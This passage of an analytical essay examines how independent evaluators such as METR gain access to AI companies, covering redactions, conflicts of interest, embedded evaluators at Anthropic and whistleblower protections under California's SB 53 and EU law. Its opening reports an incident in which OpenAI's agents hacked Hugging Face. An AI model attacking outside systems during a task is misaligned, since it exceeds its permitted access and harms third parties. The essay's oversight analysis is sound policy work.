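- They could not run the model responsible for about 95% of the attack. OpenAI said it had locked that model away from its own researchers too.
- METR accepted no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the material.
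- OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, apart from the scope and terms of the investigation. METR could state whether the redactions had removed anything important.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from that week.

A month before the report came out, METR had published its own standard for such investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thought a thorough investigation would require running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. At OpenAI, METR got the interviews and most of the transcripts, but not the main model or the training data, which it would need to find out why the agents behaved as they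 did.

One reader on LessWrong wrote that *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", arguing that METR's access to the next incident depends entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. That overstates the problem a little. OpenAI had planned on two days but twice invited the investigators back after they pointed out gaps in the data, and the published report contains plenty that is embarrassing to OpenAI. But the reader was right about the goodwill, and METR came close to agreeing. It admitted in a footnote that worry about discouraging companies from calling in outsiders had affected its judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions.

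The free computing matters less than it seems to, because METR could replace the credits with its own money. Its *Updates* records that METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and the $400,000 in credits is under 1% of that. The transcripts matter more since METR could not buy them from anybody else.

Depending on a company's goodwill can lead an evaluator to soften her reports. Suppose a tactful report is worth 10 units to the public and a blunt one 13, and the company will let her do five investigations if she is tactful but only three if she is blunt. Tact yields 50 units and bluntness 39, so she softens her reports for the public's sake, much as Thomson's officials kept quiet to protect their effectiveness. But if readers find out and believe a third less of what she writes, tact yields only about 33. Her usefulness then depends on her reputation, which she can't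 see herself gradually losing as she softens her reports. METR's footnote helps protect that reputation, because readers who know about the pressure can allow for it.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI followed within days and spoke of "editorial independence". But as of 5 October, both companies were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic seemed to have changed its position.

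Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods and conclusions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, since an evaluator who knows how one company trains its models could be very valuable to another. One measure under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators. That would protect secrets, but few staff would criticise their manager to an evaluator while a colleague was listening.

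On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with access like an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what they cover.

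Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has planned three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the highest. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish, while those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit, started in the lowest tier by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. A new evaluator therefore has to earn the right to publish freely from the company it is evaluating. Anthropic may have good reason to check that evaluators can keep secrets before giving them more access, but an evaluator that hopes to move up a tier has a reason to be agreeable in its first report.

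Anthropic said evaluators should neither own shares in the company they examine nor depend on it financially. Its first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for that work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic as a small institute might, but it has other business with Anthropic that it could lose. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no significant commercial ties of this kind. For much the same reason, American law has since 2002 barred accountants from selling many kinds of consulting services to the listed companies they audit.

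METR takes no payment from the companies for its assessments, which avoids that problem. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between companies and evaluators as lopsided anyway, because no common rules govern it. Researchers also told NPR that tests often fail to predict how a system will behave outside the test, so even a fully independent evaluator may not know whether a model is safe.

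### What METR could tell the public about Anthropic

METR had already shown that it would contradict a company that gave it access. In May 2026, after seeing non-public evidence, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that AI could automate AI research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other faults, METR thought Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded.

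In November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR published two more assessments. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and said that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

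METR published these findings even though they were unwelcome and badly timed for Anthropic. Their publication is the best evidence so far that an outsider can have deep access to a company and still disagree with it in public.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still list the kinds of evidence it was unable to discuss and freely share its main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining what drove the speed-up could give other companies a roadmap for going faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR.

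He may be right, but readers still have to trust METR because they can't follow its reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion. If METR made an honest mistake in the redacted part, scientists without its access couldn't find it, though a second evaluator with the same access could, provided it reached its own conclusions before reading METR's.

McCandlish also said this work was separate from the embedded evaluators' work. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November reports, but it has promised embedded evaluators that redactions will be narrow. How narrow will become clear only when METR, as an embedded evaluator, wants to publish something the company would rather keep private.

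Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. But Balesni said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that is true, even an evaluator who works inside the company may learn less than her access suggests. METR had asked companies to allow private interviews with staff.

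### Miles Brundage and the rules for auditors

Miles Brundage advised OpenAI on its readiness for very advanced AI. He left in October 2024, giving up his inside access, and said he wanted to publish more freely and be less biased. He later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes independent audits of AI companies and works on standards for those audits, including the terms on which auditors get access.

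The institute can decide what an auditor should see, who should pay her, and what she must disclose without knowing a company's secrets. It can therefore say things that an evaluator who hopes to be invited back might leave out. But it cannot make anyone adopt its standards. The voluntary White House accord commits six companies to outside auditors or evaluators, but each company chooses its own.

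The arrangements in which outsiders did get in compare as follows:

| | Who grants access | Who can end it | Who pays | Who approves publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabinow at SynBERC | The centre, as a condition of its grant | The centre's leaders | The NSF | The researchers |
| Fisher's students | The head of each laboratory | The head of each laboratory | The NSF | The researchers |
| Meta election studies | Meta | Meta | Meta paid for the research, but not the academics | The academics |
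| Axon's ethics board | Axon | Axon | Axon | The board |
| METR at OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | METR's donors, with free computing from OpenAI | METR, after redactions by OpenAI |
| METR embedded at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | METR, after narrow redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic reserves approval for new evaluators |

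The last two columns vary considerably, so outsiders can evidently negotiate over money and publication. In the third column, the host can always end the arrangement. Only a law giving auditors a right of entry, like the one tax inspectors have, could change that. Even government AI institutes have mostly tested companies' models by agreement.

### Legal protection for staff who report risks

An employee already has the access that evaluators negotiate for, but she lacks the freedom to tell anyone what she learns. Legislators have done more to protect that freedom than to secure access for evaluators.

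California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to punish certain employees for reporting danger. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove it would have dismissed her anyway. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to employees who report.

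The gaps are large:

- The act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Jacob Coxon, who trained models to be more capable, would probably not have qualified.
- It does not cover contractors, so an embedded evaluator has to rely on her contract.
- It does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper or to an outside body such as METR.
- Many harms fall below its threshold. Zoë Hitzig's worry about advertising in ChatGPT is one of them.

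An older California law fills part of the first gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government.

The European Union protects more people. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. The EU's AI Office had already opened an anonymous channel for such reports in November 2025. The directive also protects people who go public if they have reported a breach and nobody acted in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. But it covers only breaches of the law, so an employee who thinks her company is endangering people legally has nothing to report under it. It is also unclear how far the directive helps someone who works for an American company in San Francisco.

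The researcher with the eight-week schedule would have trouble using either law, because neither sets how long a company must test a model. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If her company had committed in its framework to five months of testing, she could report the shorter test as a breach of the act. If it had committed only to "appropriate" testing, she would have to show that the model was dangerous without the three months of tests meant to determine whether it was.
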